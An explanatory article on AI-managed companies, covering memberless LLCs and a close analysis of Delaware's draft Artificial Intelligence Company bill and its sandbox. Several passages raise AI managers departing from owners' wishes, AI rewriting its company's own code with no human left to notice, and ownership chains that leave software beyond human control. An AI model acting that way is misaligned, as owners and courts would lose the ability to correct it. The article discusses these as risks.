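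Another problem could arise even in a company with owners. Human directors might consult an AI system so often that they stop questioning its advice, much as the driver of a self-driving car stops watching the road. The directors would still be legally in charge, but the system would in effect make the decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest tracking how often managers consult the system, what they ask it, and how often they cite its answers to justify their choices. They expect it will take several disputes to work out how managers' existing legal duty to take reasonable care applies to AI advice.

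The last problem is that nobody may be able to change the company's charter after its founders leave. If Ines's agreement tells the program to buy storage only from Amazon and Oracle, and both stop selling it, no member remains to amend the agreement. The archive's founder wanted this permanence, but even an archive may need to adapt. Bayern and colleagues expected such companies to hire programmers to update the software. The programmers would have great influence over the company, although company law gives them no formal role and hardly addresses their duties.

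This prediction rested on the view that AI would remain "specific and sectorial" and dependent on human help for the foreseeable future. AI has since become much more general. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, describe general-purpose systems, and agents that plan and act with little or no human oversight. Directors can now consult one system about almost any decision, which makes the worry about informal influence more pressing. AI systems also write code, so a company might update its own software without hiring a programmer. That would help the company adapt, but it would also remove the last person likely to notice a bad change.

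## Should the law let AI run companies, and what are lawmakers doing?

People debating AI and company law often confuse three proposals. One would make an AI system a legal person that could own money and owe debts. Another would let an AI system manage a company that people own. If Rosa and Karim put a program in charge of their bicycle shop, they would still own the shop and could replace the program. The third would allow a company with no humans in it, like Ines's storage service after she withdraws.

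Lawmakers have been wary of making AI a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause, but the Commission never proposed this. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood. Those laws do not clearly prohibit the technique in the 2017 article, in which the company is the legal person and the program is its tool.

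Some scholars think an AI manager would need to be a legal person. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, the law professor Robert J. Rhee imagines AI that has become self-aware. The law could then recognize it as a person, and it could serve as a director or manager, as humans and companies do today.

But AI can do much of a manager's work without that status. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent named Luna hires employees and makes decisions about stock, prices and daily operations. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. An ordinary company can use a program this way, and the company then owes the rent and wages.

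Quinn notes that several states also recognize businesses that people govern through blockchain software. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic's idea for combining such a business with AI that would generate inventions, as DABUS does.

### Delaware's draft bill

Delaware is considering a law that would formally put AI in charge of companies. Its choice matters outside the state because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there. The plan began with a 2025 joint resolution that still needed "actual legislation" to take effect, according to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). By the end of that year, a state subcommittee was working on a framework for testing AI agents in corporate governance (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025).

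The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a new type of business managed by an AI agent. As of November 19, 2026, no legislator had introduced the bill. The local news outlet Spotlight Delaware expects one to do so in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need three-fifths of the votes in each house.

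The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes its own decisions and acts on set goals without routine human supervision. The agent would run the AIC's business and could decide when to pay profits to the owner. It would have to record every action it takes. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but it would have to describe that purpose in a public filing and stay within it.

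The bill's supporters somewhat overstate the agent's powers. Under the June draft, only the AIC's owner may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. But in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, published in Fortune, John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) wrote that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, also told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits.

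Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member. The member would supply the money and sign most official filings, and could amend the operating agreement or close the company at any time. If the AIC lost its AI agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. A court could dissolve an AIC that went longer than that without one.

The draft counts the AI agent as a "person" in provisions about the manager, but does not make it a legal person in general. It also gives the member duties of loyalty and care toward the AIC but does not expressly give the agent the same duties, which is odd because the agent makes most of the decisions. A court might fill the gap with the ordinary law of agency, which requires someone who acts for another to be loyal to them.

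### Who would pay for harm

An AIC would pay its own debts, and its member normally would not. The draft also blocks a common argument for getting around limited liability, that a company was only its owner's instrument. That protection applies only if the AIC had enough capital when the harm occurred. The member would lose it by using the AIC for fraud or for conduct the member should have known was illegal, or by letting the AIC do business the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. The member would also remain liable for its own conduct, like the careless mechanic in the bicycle shop.

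Under the draft, an AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. The draft gives no figure for this minimum, which the Secretary of State would set. Whenever the AIC falls short, the member must add money, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty.

This duty could make the liability shield much weaker than it looks. Suppose the bicycle shop, which closed with $20,000 in the bank and owed its supplier $60,000, had been an AIC with a minimum capital of $10,000. Its assets would have had to exceed $70,000, so the member would owe the company slightly more than $50,000. The supplier could enforce that duty and collect the full debt.

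A court might reject this reading, because another provision makes an AIC solely responsible for its debts. But if the reading is right, an AIC would protect its owner less than an ordinary LLC does, even though Zeberkiewicz compared an AIC to "any limited liability company".

Critics disagree about whether the shield is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Ann Lipton questioned on the Business Law Prof Blog whether it would protect owners as intended, according to Jenkins's *Alternative Entities* (2026).

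Both concerns could be justified, because the member's duty to add money is worth only as much as the member's assets. During the trial, the member must be a company or other entity, so the people behind it would usually have limited liability. When it applies, the member must prove that it has enough capital, but the draft does not clearly require it to keep that much capital afterward. The draft also does not require liability insurance.

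The draft deals more directly with intent, a problem Jake Feiler's article in the Hastings journal raised about robots. Courts would presume that an AI agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that both the agent and the AIC knew whatever the agent could work out from its training. This would help a customer suing an AIC for deception, but not prosecutors trying to prove what the agent's creator intended, which was LoPucki's concern.

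### A supervised trial, with confidential records

At first, AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses operate under relaxed rules. The program would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. A committee would choose the participants. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, or people they designate.

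Applicants would have to describe the risks to the public, plan how to wind down the business, and swear that they can shut off the AI agent. They could ask for exemptions from particular state laws and licensing rules. The agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer-protection laws would always apply.

The vetoes could matter in medicine, for example. A Delaware law that took effect in April 2026 bars AI agents from holding licenses as doctors or nurses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An AIC could ask for an exemption, but the agency in charge of those licenses could refuse.

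Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to name its member, give the test's end date, explain where to send complaints, and make clear that Delaware has not endorsed it. Anyone who did business with it would have to bring any dispute over the transaction to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which could burden a small supplier in California. The Secretary of State could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve.

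The trial would also be narrower than its publicity suggests. An AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, this would let an AIC sell cloud storage to a company but not to a person, and a shop like Andon Market could not serve walk-in customers as an AIC. If the drafters intended this limit, it would protect consumers better than any of the disclosures, but the draft's repeated references to consumer protection suggest they may not have intended it.

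The public would learn little about individual tests, because records that the state obtains from applicants and participants, including their periodic reports, would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. Officials could share these records with other agencies, auditors and grand juries. They could also publish general results, and would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test.

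Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say the trial would leave legislators "a full record" for deciding what to do next, but legislators might have to decide whether to renew the act before they see the final report. The state could take up to six months after the bill's enactment to start the 30-month program, and the entire act would expire after 36 months.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since applicants would have to reveal business plans and details of their software. But the draft also exempts complaints from public-records requests, so a supplier deciding whether to trust an AIC could not use them to find out whether earlier suppliers had complained.

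### How an AIC differs from a memberless LLC

Bayern's technique and the Delaware bill both put software in charge of a company, but they treat ownership very differently.

| | Memberless LLC | Delaware AIC during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | None after the founder leaves | Exactly one, which must be a Delaware entity |
| Decision-maker | Any program or rule that the agreement adopts | An AI agent |
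| Who can change the agreement | Possibly nobody | The member |
| Capital | No special minimum | A minimum that the Secretary of State sets |
| State approval | An ordinary filing | Approval by the committee |
| If the last member leaves | May continue, if Bayern is right | Dissolves |

The last row shows that the Delaware General Assembly draft rules out ownerless AICs. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change this. Bayern's argument for memberless LLCs, by contrast, depends on founders being able to override the uniform act's 90-day deadline.

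However, the member that the draft requires need not be human. An AIC cannot own another AIC, but the draft doesn't prohibit an ordinary LLC that follows a program's decisions from owning one. Two LLCs that owned each other, as in Bayern's 2015 essay, could therefore put software in control of both the AIC and its member. The draft requires human contacts, including a representative who acts for the member, but they need not own the business or make its decisions.

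The committee would probably reject such an applicant, but this safeguard might end with the trial. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that if the trial goes well, the state wants to move the AIC law "out of the sandbox" and into its permanent statutes. If the permanent version had no committee, it would need a rule about who ultimately owns the member.

### Is the new company worth creating?

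Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law is ready, and that a ban would probably fail. A legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give injured people someone to sue. They warn that without a careful American option, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They also point out that the modern corporation was controversial when it was new.

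The argument about accountability is weaker than it sounds. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the issue, said that no clear party is accountable when AI agents cause harm, and mentioned that Morgan Stanley gives agents access to stock trading platforms. But if one of the bank's own agents makes a bad trade, the bank is accountable for it. People who release software anonymously are the ones who are hard to hold accountable, and they are unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

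It is also unclear how many honest businesses would apply. An ordinary Delaware LLC already protects its owners and can let software make its everyday decisions. An AIC would add protection against claims that it was merely its owner's instrument, and might be exempt from some state rules. In return, its owner would accept capital requirements, official supervision, a $1,000 annual tax and perhaps a ban on serving individual customers. The better argument for the trial is that legislators would learn how AI-managed companies behave before writing permanent rules. However, the confidentiality provisions would make it harder for anyone else to check the legislators' conclusions.

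Jenkins, a writer on corporate law, objects to the idea altogether, asking why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability. The objection has force because the draft excludes only banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz chuckled and said "fair enough", but added that he did not think a company would do that in the real world. The committee could turn down such an application, and the Secretary of State could demand a lot of capital. Still, it would be safer to exclude the most dangerous industries in the statute than to assume that no company would try to enter them.

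In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee proposes that owners exert more control over AI managers by using contracts to give them duties of loyalty and care, requiring owner approval for specific decisions, and monitoring the AI closely. These measures are meant to address misalignment, by which Rhee means AI conduct that departs from what the owners want. They would help less when the owners want something harmful.

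The Delaware draft lets the member monitor the AIC by giving the member access to all of its records. It is less clear whether the member could insist on approving major purchases. The AI agent must follow the operating agreement, but the agreement cannot change the rule that puts the agent in charge. An explicit right for the member to approve major decisions would remove the doubt.

Delaware's own interests are another reason for caution. Taxes and fees on companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". LoPucki had warned about this incentive. Patibanda-Sanchez would also chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the program and the founder of the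 company building it presented the plan together.

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. In the title of his press release, which Targeted News Service carried, Comer also complained of a "lack of transparency". Spotlight Delaware had found no clear evidence that a large company or lobbying group requested the bill. But in April, the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency, and Meyer replied, "On it!" Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot. Meyer's office said it was reviewing Comer's letter.
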